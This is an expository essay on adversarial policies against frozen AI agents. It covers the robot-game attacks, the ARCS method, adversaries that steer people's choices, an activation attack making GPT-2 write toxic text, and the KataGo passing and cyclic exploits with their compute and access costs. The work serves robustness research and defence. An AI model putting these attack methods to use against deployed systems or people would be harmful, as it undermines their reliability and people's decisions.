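An exploit is a threat only if an attacker can find it in a practical amount of time. Gleave compares the victim to a chess player who forgets every game, which explains why the search may be quick. A normal player who falls into a trap soon learns to avoid it, but a player with no memory falls into it every time. The attacker can try a thousand odd moves, keep the one that drew the worst reply and build on it, without understanding why it works.

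To see how much repetition helps, suppose that one game in 100,000 happens to contain a line that beats the victim. The chance of seeing at least one such line in N games is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

After 1,000 games the chance is about 1%, and after a million it is more than 99.99%. The real odds are unknown and could be far worse for the attacker. But when an unusual move helps even a little, reinforcement learning makes that move more likely in later games, so it does better than blind repetition.

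Wu and colleagues defend these terms against the objection that real opponents learn from defeat. They argue that the developer of an online game can't retrain its agent after every match, because retraining takes a great many games and can damage the agent's ordinary play. Gleave's team was trying to build victims that could be fooled once and then adapt, but he told Filan that this was hard. Reinforcement learning is so slow that a robot could lose many games of football before it had even a million steps of experience.

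Faster learning might not be a complete defence either. A victim that learns during play still follows a fixed learning rule, and an attacker can practise against that rule. People learn quickly, so they are a good test of this defence.

### Adversaries trained to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained adversaries to influence people's choices in three simple tasks. Training an adversary takes far too many trials to use people directly, so they recorded people doing each task and trained a small neural network to predict their next choice. They froze this network, used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, and then tested the adversary on new volunteers recruited online.

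The network takes the place of the forgetful chess player. Its memory within each run of the task lets it imitate how people learn from what has just happened, but the adversary can restart it any number of times.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square in total, and it tried to make people prefer one square, the target. The researchers built their model from 484 people's data and tested the adversary on another 157. These volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. Simulations suggested that the adversary rewarded the target square heavily at the start, then assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely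 to choose it, so people never saw most of those rewards.

Another task tested self-control by having people press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when the rare shape appeared, and it received no information about the person's responses. The 139 volunteers made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random.

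The third task most resembles a contest between two players. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any part of it. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its earnings returned a lot in the early rounds to encourage investment, then returned less, and kept everything in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 volunteers than a player that repaid random amounts.

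These results are some evidence that a skilled attacker can exploit people too, even when they learn during play. In the task with the squares, the adversary exploited people by controlling what they learned.

But the effects were much milder than the robots' collapse. It is sensible to prefer the square that has given more rewards, and two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect. The adversary also controlled the rewards in one task and the order of the shapes in another, which is more power than an opponent in a game has. And it trained against a model of people in general, whereas Gleave imagined an attacker who could replay one particular person, so his guess about himself is still untested.

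### Better attacks on the same victims

If the strength of the attack matters, a better attack should win more often against the same victim. Several teams have tested this, mostly on the robots from the original experiments.

The original method rewarded the adversary only for winning, which gave it no hint about where the victim was weak. Wu and colleagues added a bonus for disturbing the victim:

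bonus = change in the victim's next action − change in the victim's next observation

The adversary earns the largest bonus when a small change in what the victim observes produces a large change in the victim's actions. To estimate the bonus, the researchers trained one network to imitate the victim and another to predict the victim's next observation. They also gave the bonus more weight when the adversary's body seemed to strongly influence the victim's decision.

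In You Shall Not Pass, their adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with about 50% for the original method. They reached a 50% win rate in about 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In simulated Pong, the win rate rose from 90% to 100%. With random weights, the win rate in You Shall Not Pass fell to about 40%, so the improvement depended on using information about the victim.

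Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, tailored the adversary's reward to each victim. Their method, ARCS, uses GPT-4o, a large language model, to write four candidate reward functions. An adversary trains briefly with each one, GPT-4o picks the most successful, and the process repeats for four rounds. ARCS then identifies critical states, where a bad action would harm the victim most, and gives the adversary extra reward for disturbing the victim in those states.

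Jiang and colleagues compared ARCS with the original method and with a 2021 method by Guo, Wu and colleagues, which trains the adversary to lower the victim's reward as well as raise its own. These goals are identical in a strictly zero-sum game, so the change should matter most when the scoring isn't quite zero-sum.

| Task | Original method | Guo's method | ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 65% |
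| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| Driving: merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 60% |
| Driving: leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Driving: another car cutting in | 27% | 33% | 54% |

ARCS raised the attack's success rate by 23 to 34 percentage points over the original method. Most of the gain came from the new reward functions, since training on critical states added only three to seven points. A separate test supports the idea that the victims' weaknesses are concentrated at certain moments. Forcing the Sumo victim to act at random in critical states raised its failure rate from 65% to 88%, while forcing the same number of random actions at other times raised it only to 68%.

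But these gains are less impressive next to the results that Gleave and colleagues published. Their best adversary won 86% of its games in You Shall Not Pass, about the same as ARCS. When other teams reran the original method, their adversaries won only about half of their games. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to luck in the random starting points, since they averaged eight training runs, while Gleave and colleagues had kept the best of five. At least in this game, the newer methods seem to make a good adversary easier to train without making the best one much better.

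It's also unclear how much of the improvement in Sumo comes from exploiting the victim. The reward function ARCS produced for that game rewards standing upright, controlling the ring and gaining a physical advantage. An adversary trained this way may win because it wrestles better or because it exploits the victim, and we can't tell which from the win rate.

### Reading the victim's network

An attacker can also gain from access to the victim's internal workings. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested this in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained several kinds of adversary against them for the same number of steps. Ordinary adversaries saw only the game, while others also received information from inside the victim at every step, such as the probabilities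 of its possible actions, its estimate of its future reward, or the activations in the last layer of its network.

All the adversaries with inside information did better than the ordinary one. Those that saw the victim's activations scored as well after 5 million steps as the ordinary adversary did after 50 million. By contrast, Wu and colleagues gained almost nothing by using the victim's real network instead of their imitation of it, probably because they used the network only to guide training, whereas the football adversaries could respond to the victim's activations during the game.

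Inside information helped less in two other experiments by Casper and colleagues. In one, they attacked GPT-2, an early language model, by training an adversary to alter its internal activations so that it produced toxic text. Inside information made the training faster, but the final result was about the same. This attack also goes well beyond what an adversarial policy can do, since such a policy can only make legal moves. In the other experiment, they trained a simulated running robot to withstand interference from an adversary, and found no clear benefit from giving that adversary inside information.

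The victims in these comparisons stayed the same, so their weakness alone can't explain why some adversaries won more often than others. But better attacks on agents like the robots can't show that a good agent would lose.

### Attacks that win by sabotage

An attack can also look strong because the adversary succeeds in a trivial way, such as by not collecting coins in the coin-collecting game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that example and proposes a way to rule out such sabotage in cooperative games.

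The paper illustrates the problem with a small game. The victim chooses A or B. Its partner's options include D, which is the best reply to B, and E, which scores −1 whatever the victim does. An ordinary adversary always chooses E. The victim learns nothing from this, because neither of its options would have helped.

The proposed solution is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best response to at least one partner it could have had. If U_v is the victim's expected score, the adversary's problem becomes

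minimise U_v(π_v, π_a), subject to π_a being a best response to some policy π′

The adversary can no longer choose E, because E is never the best reply. Against a victim that plays A, the adversary chooses D, which would have worked well with B. The victim can learn from this, and it ends up choosing A and B equally often, which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

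Rational Policy Gradient is an algorithm for training such adversaries. It rewards the adversary only for doing well with a separate partner, called a manipulator, and never for hurting the victim. The manipulator is rewarded when the victim fails, so it learns to play in ways that teach the adversary habits that are bad for the victim.

The paper reports that this attack finds non-trivial flaws even in agents that have finished training. In the small game, for instance, a victim that always plays A fails with a partner that expects B. Such failures fit the training version of the weak-victim explanation quite well. In cooperative games, self-play encourages an agent to avoid its partner's weaknesses instead of exposing them, so it may never learn to work with anyone who plays differently.

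A policy that sabotages its partner can still satisfy the rationality condition. If one possible partner blocks the only door in a shared kitchen so that nobody can score, every policy is a best response to that partner, including sabotage. The algorithm gives some protection, because an adversary has nothing to learn from a partner with whom every action earns the same reward.

In a zero-sum game, the policy that hurts the victim most is also the best response to the victim, so it meets the condition.

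### Can an attack be strong if the adversary loses to beginners?

An attack method can be strong even if most amateurs can beat the adversary it produces. The method trains the adversary only to get good results against a particular victim. A good general player has to handle many opponents, but the adversary gets no reward for doing so, so one should expect it to play badly against everyone else.

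Dezfouli and colleagues measured how much of an adversary's success depends on this fit. Besides the adversary for people, they trained one for the same task against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each adversary made the model it had trained on choose the target square about 74% to 76% of the time. When they swapped the adversaries, the figures fell to 55% and 58%, not far above the 50% baseline.

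This answers the objection but also narrows the disagreement, because an adversary can only be fitted to a victim that has some fault. The strong-attack explanation therefore depends on the victim having a blind spot, but it also holds that nearly every agent has one and that an attacker can find it with reasonable effort.

We can test this by changing the victim, the attacker's budget, the repair or the setting. The table has one column for each version of the weak-victim explanation.

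| What changes | Weak victim: low general skill | Weak victim: gaps left by self-play | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's skill | Adversaries stop winning once victims play very well | Even superhuman victims can lose if their training left gaps | Even superhuman victims lose, however they trained |
| Attack budget | Beating a good victim costs about as much as training a better player | The cost depends on how hard the remaining gaps are to reach | A small fraction of the victim's training budget is enough, and better methods or access reduce it further |
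| Repair | More ordinary training removes the problem | Practice against a wide enough variety of opponents removes it | The repaired victim beats the old adversary, but a new one wins at a similar cost |
| Other games and training methods | Poor agents lose and good ones don't, whatever the game or method | Agents that learned in other ways, or from more varied opponents, are much safer | Frozen agents lose in most complex games, whatever the training method |

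## Whether superhuman skill and deeper search protect an agent: the attacks on KataGo

In his lecture, Gleave gave two hypotheses behind the attack on KataGo. The first was that adversaries win only because their victims play badly, so a player far better than any human should be safe. The second was that adversarial examples exploit quick, intuitive judgement, so a system that plans before acting would not be vulnerable. Attacking KataGo tests both, because it is much stronger than the best professionals and searches through possible continuations before it moves.

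Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit. Every Go opponent tries to make the other player fail, so a good average record should be better evidence of worst-case performance in Go than in a task like image recognition.

One warning sign came from a Go position that Michael Dennis, who had also worked on the robots, had built by hand. Black can always win it by connecting two of its separate groups whenever White plays between them. Black has to do this without a mistake for many moves, which is easy for a person, but when KataGo played the position against a copy of itself, it lost 40% of the games as Black. No real game would reach that position, so the researchers still had to find out whether an opponent could get KataGo into similar trouble from an empty board.

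### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side's score is the number of its stones on the board plus the number of empty points that border only its own stones. White also received 6.5 points in these experiments to make up for moving second.

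Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups will survive. Players call a group dead once its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs need a mechanical rule instead. Wang and colleagues used a modified version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go. This version removes stones only if their owner couldn't save them even with an unlimited number of moves in a row.

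### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with a forecast of who will win. The program can play directly from these probabilities, which is called playing "without search". Normally, it uses them to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits.

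At each of its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the current position and c is the position after the move. V(c) is the average forecast over the positions the search has examined beyond c, p(c) is the probability that the network gave the move, and S is the number of positions examined so far beyond x or c. The constant α sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves with good forecasts so far, and the second favours moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a mirrored rule that favours the moves worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

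During self-play, the network learns to imitate the moves the search chose and to predict who won. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

### How strong KataGo is

Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength without search in two ways. The first used rankings on KGS, an online Go server, where three bots running a slightly weaker KataGo network without search ranked alongside players from Europe's top 100. These rankings are only a rough guide, since people play less carefully online than in tournaments and some cheat. People can also play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it, which is a mild form of adversarial attack.

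The other estimate used Elo ratings, which turn a rating difference d into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means winning about 91% of games. The researchers started from ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. A program could plausibly win 20 games in a row with a true win rate as low as about 83%, but the researchers assumed that ELF would beat the best human 90% of the time. They then linked ELF's rating to KataGo's through games between programs.

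On this scale the best human was rated 3,845. KataGo was rated about 2,740 without search, the level of a weak professional, and about 3,060 with eight visits, which would put it in the world's top 500. It passed the best human at around 128 visits and reached about 4,500 at 512.

The calculation assumes that strength is transitive at high levels of play, which the experiment called into question. But the chain uses only ordinary programs playing normal Go, and KataGo's margin at several thousand visits is large. A moderate error in the ratings would still leave it well ahead of any human in normal play.

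KataGo was a clearer test than the program that Timbers and colleagues had attacked, a private copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. But nobody had tested the copy against people, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that its strength was somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly better than the best human.

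### Training the adversary

Wang and colleagues trained the adversary by victim-play, with a method otherwise close to KataGo's own.

The main change was to the search. A normal Go program models its opponent's moves with its own network. That would miss the most useful attacks, because the search would reject a trap that works only if the opponent blunders. The researchers therefore made the adversary's search use the adversary's network for its own turns and KataGo's network for KataGo's replies. If KataGo's network tends not to respond to a threat, the search can then find that the threat works.

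This method predicts KataGo very well when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. A more accurate variant runs KataGo's entire search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single move could take almost 2.5 million visits, so the researchers mostly used the faster method.

The adversary's network started with random weights because the threat model did not give the attacker KataGo's weights, and because the researchers wanted the adversary to explore unusual play instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. A random player loses virtually every game to a strong one, but with KataGo's training method it can still learn something about Go from a defeat, because the network also has to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end.

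The researchers also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult opponents. The adversary that eventually beat KataGo with search started against a small, early version of the program. It moved on to the next version each time it won more than half of its games, until it had worked through 11 versions and reached the strongest network of the time. The researchers then raised that network's search in stages from 2 visits to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

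The adversary was much smaller than KataGo. Its network needed about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position, and in its main matches it used 600 visits per move regardless of how many KataGo used.

### The passing attack

The first successful adversary was trained only against versions of KataGo that didn't search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest of them.

The adversary secured one corner and left nearly all of the rest of the board to KataGo, apart from some scattered stones of its own that a human would regard as dead. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the rules, these stones stayed on the board because they could in principle still survive. The large empty areas around them bordered both colours and so counted for neither player, which left the adversary's corner as enough to win.

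Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games, and KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's small network predicted the same results almost perfectly, so neural networks can judge these positions. The researchers suspect that KataGo's network failed because the positions were so unlike the games it had trained on.

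Some Go players doubted that this was a real flaw, because KataGo would have won under human scoring. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, reply that KataGo was not built with any knowledge of how people play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. They add that the fault may have survived for years because it gave human opponents no advantage. Wang and colleagues also point out that KataGo had trained under these rules more than any others, that its network receives the rules as an input, and that they had switched off the optional settings that make it pass early for human opponents.

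A better reason to discount the passing attack is that a little search almost eliminates it. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. The more compute-intensive method of predicting KataGo's replies raised it to 88%, but that version won only 8% of games at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32. Search protected KataGo against this fault, as the second hypothesis predicts.

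Exploiting KataGo also took little skill when it wasn't searching. A scripted opponent that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to that opponent and to one that played random moves over the whole board. The robots in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo almost always beat random opponents, so a network with strong Go skills did worse against random play than they did.

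The researchers fixed the fault with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory it can't lose. With this rule in place, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. The defended version won 46% of games against the original, both without search and with 2,048 visits, so the rule had little effect on KataGo's normal strength.

But the rule also introduced a fault. In some standoffs, called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The defended KataGo isn't allowed to pass, so it gives its stones away. One adversary learned to create these standoffs and beat the defended version consistently, but lost to the original. So the researchers needed to test any later adversary against the original too, to make sure it wasn't just exploiting the rule.

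### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the defended version and got an adversary that played quite differently. It won by capturing a large, ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert amateur player on the team, analyzes a typical game in *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. An early version of the adversary plays White, and the defended KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits.

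The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, the adversary began to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. This group was dead by any normal judgement. Elsewhere, the adversary mostly played on the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo control the centre. Pelrine's team suspected that this helped later, because KataGo often left moves unanswered in areas where it was already strong.

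Starting at move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding KataGo's stones in the top left, using the supposedly dead stones to help. KataGo's stones formed a loop around some of the adversary's stones, while others closed in from outside. Such loops are rare in ordinary games, and KataGo's network tends to greatly overestimate how safe they are.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. The necessary moves were straightforward, and according to *Game analysis* even someone who had been playing for a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The adversary won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

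The attack needs room for these loops. The adversary formed them, and won, only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

The final version of the adversary played the following matches.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
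| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The 97.3% win rate against the original shows that the adversary wasn't relying on the patch. At 4,096 visits KataGo is far stronger than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain why it lost nearly every game to an adversary trained with about 14% as much computing.

The result doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because either would produce the results in the table. Self-play may have given KataGo too little practice with loops, which is the training version of the weak-victim explanation. Or an attacker might be able to find an equally bad weakness in almost any player, given a frozen copy of it.

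The games are usually lopsided. *Cyclic attack*, another page on the project's website, lists ten games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, mostly by well over 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The attack usually either captures the large group or fails after giving up most of the board.

### How late the forecast turns

KataGo's forecasts give almost no warning of the capture. For most of a typical losing game, the network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary takes the group, when it is much too late to save it.

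The researchers also measured the average error in these forecasts at 4,096 visits. In games the adversary won, KataGo's forecasts were less accurate than in self-play for most of the game, and became about as accurate only 40 to 50 moves from the end. The adversary's forecasts were less confident and changed much more gradually.

In some games, KataGo's forecast swings back and forth before it settles. *Game analysis* describes one such game, played at 4,096 visits. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% at move 248 and below 1% at its next turn. The estimate was above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group at move 273.

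The swings happened during a ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing a single stone. KataGo's search may have found the capture in some positions but missed it in others, where the fight delayed the capture further. Either way, the network's high confidence did not mean the group was safe.

### How much deeper search helps

Search makes KataGo harder to beat. After about 200 million training steps, the adversary was winning more than 95% of games against KataGo without search. Gleave and colleagues report in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the adversary needed about 300 million more steps to win reliably at 4,096 visits. Its win rate still fell as KataGo searched more, from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million.

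The last two rows of the table are less precise than the others because each is based on only 50 games. The 95% confidence interval for the adversary's win rate is about 69% to 90% at one million visits and about 58% to 83% at ten million. These intervals overlap too much to tell whether the last tenfold increase in visits helped KataGo, although the overall drop from 97% is too large to be chance. The researchers also ran the largest searches on 1,024 parallel threads to finish the games in a reasonable time, and using more threads tends to weaken KataGo at a given number of visits.

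Pelrine tested the effect of search more directly by taking ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and finding the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

But an adversary can learn to set traps that take more moves to close. The researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of its group in 25 lost games at each of two search levels. The average was 6.4 moves when an earlier adversary faced KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 when the final adversary faced it with ten million. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

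This delay matters because the search averages forecasts from the same network that misjudges the loop. Examining more positions helps little if the network rates the loop as safe in nearly all of them. The search has to look far enough ahead to find the capture, and each extra move of delay multiplies the number of continuations it may have to examine first.

The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. Ten million visits already takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many in its games against professionals. Unlimited search would play perfectly, but no practical amount of search reliably fixes this fault.

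The decline in the adversary's win rate also comes partly from a weakness in the attack. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo weren't searching, so it sometimes delays a capture because it wrongly predicts that KataGo will leave the group undefended. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and Pelrine found that it had lost five of them from winning positions. When the researchers let it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five, although one of them took 100,000 simulated visits. If it had won those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

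Gleave had predicted that an adversary would beat a network playing without search, and that search would make the network much harder to beat. He was right on both counts, but search fixed only the network's tendency to pass too early.

### Amateurs, the adversary and KataGo

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary in both games reported on the project's *Human games* page. He won by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White, and he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points with each colour. The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, the level of a novice.

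The adversary was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted that its human opponents would play like KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed the results much, since the adversary also does badly against some versions of KataGo that weren't its target.

These results complete the cycle the researchers were looking for. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs.

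Elo ratings can't describe the adversary's results. KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits should be above 4,500. The adversary's 95.7% win rate against it would put the adversary roughly 540 points higher, at over 5,000, which is more than 1,000 points above the best human. But the adversary ranked as a novice when it played people on KGS.

Similarly, adversaries that reliably beat KataGo's strongest network when it played without search did much worse against one of its earliest and weakest networks. A Go expert on the team compared the weak network to a human beginner. It didn't seem to recognise the trap, but it made so many unnecessary defensive moves that it often saved its group by accident. The strongest network had learned not to waste moves on groups that looked safe, which is normally good play but left it open to this attack.

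The simplified spinning-top theory of Czarnecki and colleagues doesn't fit these results, because novices, professionals and KataGo would all have to be in the same layer. So the theory is a poor guide to how a frozen program, even a very strong one, will do against an opponent trained to beat it.

The attacks don't contradict the weaker result that Czarnecki and colleagues prove, because it guarantees nothing about a single fixed program. They also don't show that cycles are common among strong players who are simply trying to win. Wang and colleagues found this cycle only by searching for ways to beat one particular victim, and as far as they know, none of the enthusiasts and professionals who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited either fault.

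### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

Pelrine learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. After his wins, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can beat it. The post originally called Go "unsolved", but its author changed the word after commenters objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-sized Go.

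One commenter had also called the original framing misleading, because people could beat KataGo only after another program had used a great deal of computation to find the strategy. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit for winning, and that the source of a player's knowledge doesn't affect the score. Pelrine also had to understand the idea well enough to apply it in new positions, since nobody can memorise a reply to every possible move.

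The commenter then imagined someone using a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, querying it millions of times to find a flaw. It would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. The author expected that Carlsen had flaws too, but that only a very strong player could exploit them. If so, KataGo has a kind of weakness that top humans lack. But this is a guess, because nobody can practise a million times against a human champion who never adapts.

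Gleave and colleagues keep the word "superhuman" but distinguish a program's average performance from its worst case. They write in their 2023 essay that a system can surpass top professionals in common situations and still do worse than an amateur in certain others. On this view, KataGo is superhuman on average but not in its worst case, and one shouldn't infer superhuman worst-case performance from superhuman average performance.

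I find this distinction hard to avoid, but an average also depends on who the opponents are.

 

Suppose that KataGo wins 99% of its games against people who don't know the cyclic attack and 5% against people who do. If one opponent in a hundred knows the attack, KataGo still wins about 98% of its games. If half of them know it, KataGo wins only 52%, although the program hasn't changed. KataGo earned its superhuman record against opponents who played in the usual ways, so that record is a poor guide to how it will do against people who have learned the attack.

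## How much computing, access and skill an attacker needs

The harder the cyclic attack is to discover and learn, the fewer of KataGo's opponents will know it. The resources an attack needs also matter to the dispute over weak victims and strong attacks, because a win rate means little without them. Anyone with enough computers could train a Go program for long enough to beat KataGo, but that would show only that KataGo doesn't play perfectly, which nobody disputes.

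Training a stronger all-round player would also be a slow way to beat KataGo. When Wang and colleagues ran their experiments, KataGo's developers were already training larger networks, which may have been up to 150 Elo points stronger than the version under attack. A 150-point lead means winning about 70% of games. The cyclic adversary won over 95% with much less training than KataGo had received. Wang and colleagues would consider a quick way to train a stronger all-round player an important result, but would hesitate to call it an attack.

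### Three yardsticks

Tseng and colleagues propose three measures of how robust an agent is.

The first is human robustness. A program is not human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, making some of its decisions without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. An observer who knows everything about the game picks which decisions to hand over, because otherwise the person would need to know the program's faults in advance or outplay it throughout. The word "deliberately" rules out lucky habits. For instance, some beginners rush to capture stones that can't escape anyway, which wastes moves but can accidentally spoil a trap.

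Go programs lose to the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues studied, even though an amateur could nearly always save the game by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captured the ring.

The second measure, training-compute robustness, is the price of a winning adversary. For a policy π and a number p between 0 and 1, it is

R_p(π) = the least computing that can train an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

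R_p(π) is the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a fraction p of its games against the victim π, using no more computing per move than π does. Dividing R_p(π) by the computing used to train π gives a relative figure. Nobody can try every possible attack, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on R_p(π). One upper limit requires no experiment, because a policy wins half of its games against a copy of itself. A 50% win rate therefore never requires more computing than the victim's own training did, and an attacker who has the victim's weights can copy it without any training.

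The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this improvement against an adversary with the improvement against a copy of the program whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary, the extra search isn't removing the fault.

We can make a rough version of this comparison for KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that 50 times as much search adds about 834 Elo points to an older KataGo network. If the same trend holds, going from 4,096 visits to a million adds about 1,170 points. An ordinary opponent that won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits would then win only about 4% at a million, but the cyclic adversary still won 82%. The trend may flatten at such high visit counts, but it would have to flatten a great deal to explain the gap. By contrast,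 32 visits were enough to stop the passing attack, so KataGo does well on the third measure against that attack, although it fails the first two.

### The computing bill

Wang and colleagues measure computing in V100 GPU-days, each equal to one day of computing on a V100, a graphics processor made for data centres.

| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack | KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 GPU-days of training | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
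| Share of KataGo's GPU-days | 0.13% | 14.0% | |
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| Share of KataGo's games | 0.16% | 1.8% | |

The least certain number is KataGo's own total. Its developers recorded the hardware they used for the last private training run, which lasted 157 days:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 GPU-days

Each product is days multiplied by processors. Volunteers then continued the training on their own machines, and nobody recorded the total computing used. The attacked version was trained on about 2.36 times as much data as the best network from the private run. Wang and colleagues multiplied 6,730 GPU-days by this ratio to estimate the total. They assumed that the volunteers' data took at least as much computing per unit to produce, since it came from larger networks and deeper searches. Tseng and colleagues later put the total at 21,681 GPU-days,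 which would reduce the computing used for the cyclic attack from 14% of the victim's to about 10%.

The paper's 14% is a better measure of the computing needed for the cyclic attack than the figure of less than 5% that Gleave gave in his 2023 lecture. Gleave was counting training steps, the updates to the network, of which the adversary took about 545 million to KataGo's 11.8 billion. The 14% also includes the extra computing needed to play against a KataGo that searches heavily. By the end of the adversary's training, KataGo was examining 131,072 positions before each move, so a single game took far more computing than an ordinary self-play game.

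The adversary used most of its training compute learning to beat KataGo with search. According to Tseng and colleagues, it had used 164 GPU-days, about 1% of KataGo's total, when it first learned to beat KataGo without search. After 750 GPU-days it won 65% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, and after 1,206 it won 94%. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised that win rate by less than two percentage points, though they also gave the adversary practice against deeper searches. An attacker satisfied with a 94% win rate could therefore have stopped after using 7.6% as much compute as KataGo's training.

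Whether the cyclic attack needed much computing depends on the comparison. Its computing as a share of the victim's falls whenever the victim trains for longer, even if the attack uses the same amount. In absolute terms, the attack needed a lot. An early KataGo beat the programs ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after only 513 GPU-days, so the attack took more than four times as much computing as it once took to build one of the world's best Go programs.

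By Wang and colleagues' estimates, however, that early program would win fewer than one game in a hundred against the later KataGo they attacked. The strongest network in the original KataGo paper, using 1,600 visits, was about 940 Elo points weaker than the attacked version was with 512 visits. If KataGo had lost because it was generally weak, beating it should have taken about as much computing as training a better player, but the adversary needed far less.

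The adversary also needed little computing to run. About half of its 600 visits per move queried KataGo's network and the rest queried the adversary's own much smaller one, so it used roughly 7% as much computing per move as KataGo did at 4,096 visits. Giving it more than 600 visits didn't help and may have made it slightly worse, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

### What the attacker needs access to

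Wang and colleagues say an attacker has gray-box access if they can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has this access, whether the program is open-source or commercial. The adversary's curriculum also relied on old versions of KataGo, which were available because the project publishes its whole training history.

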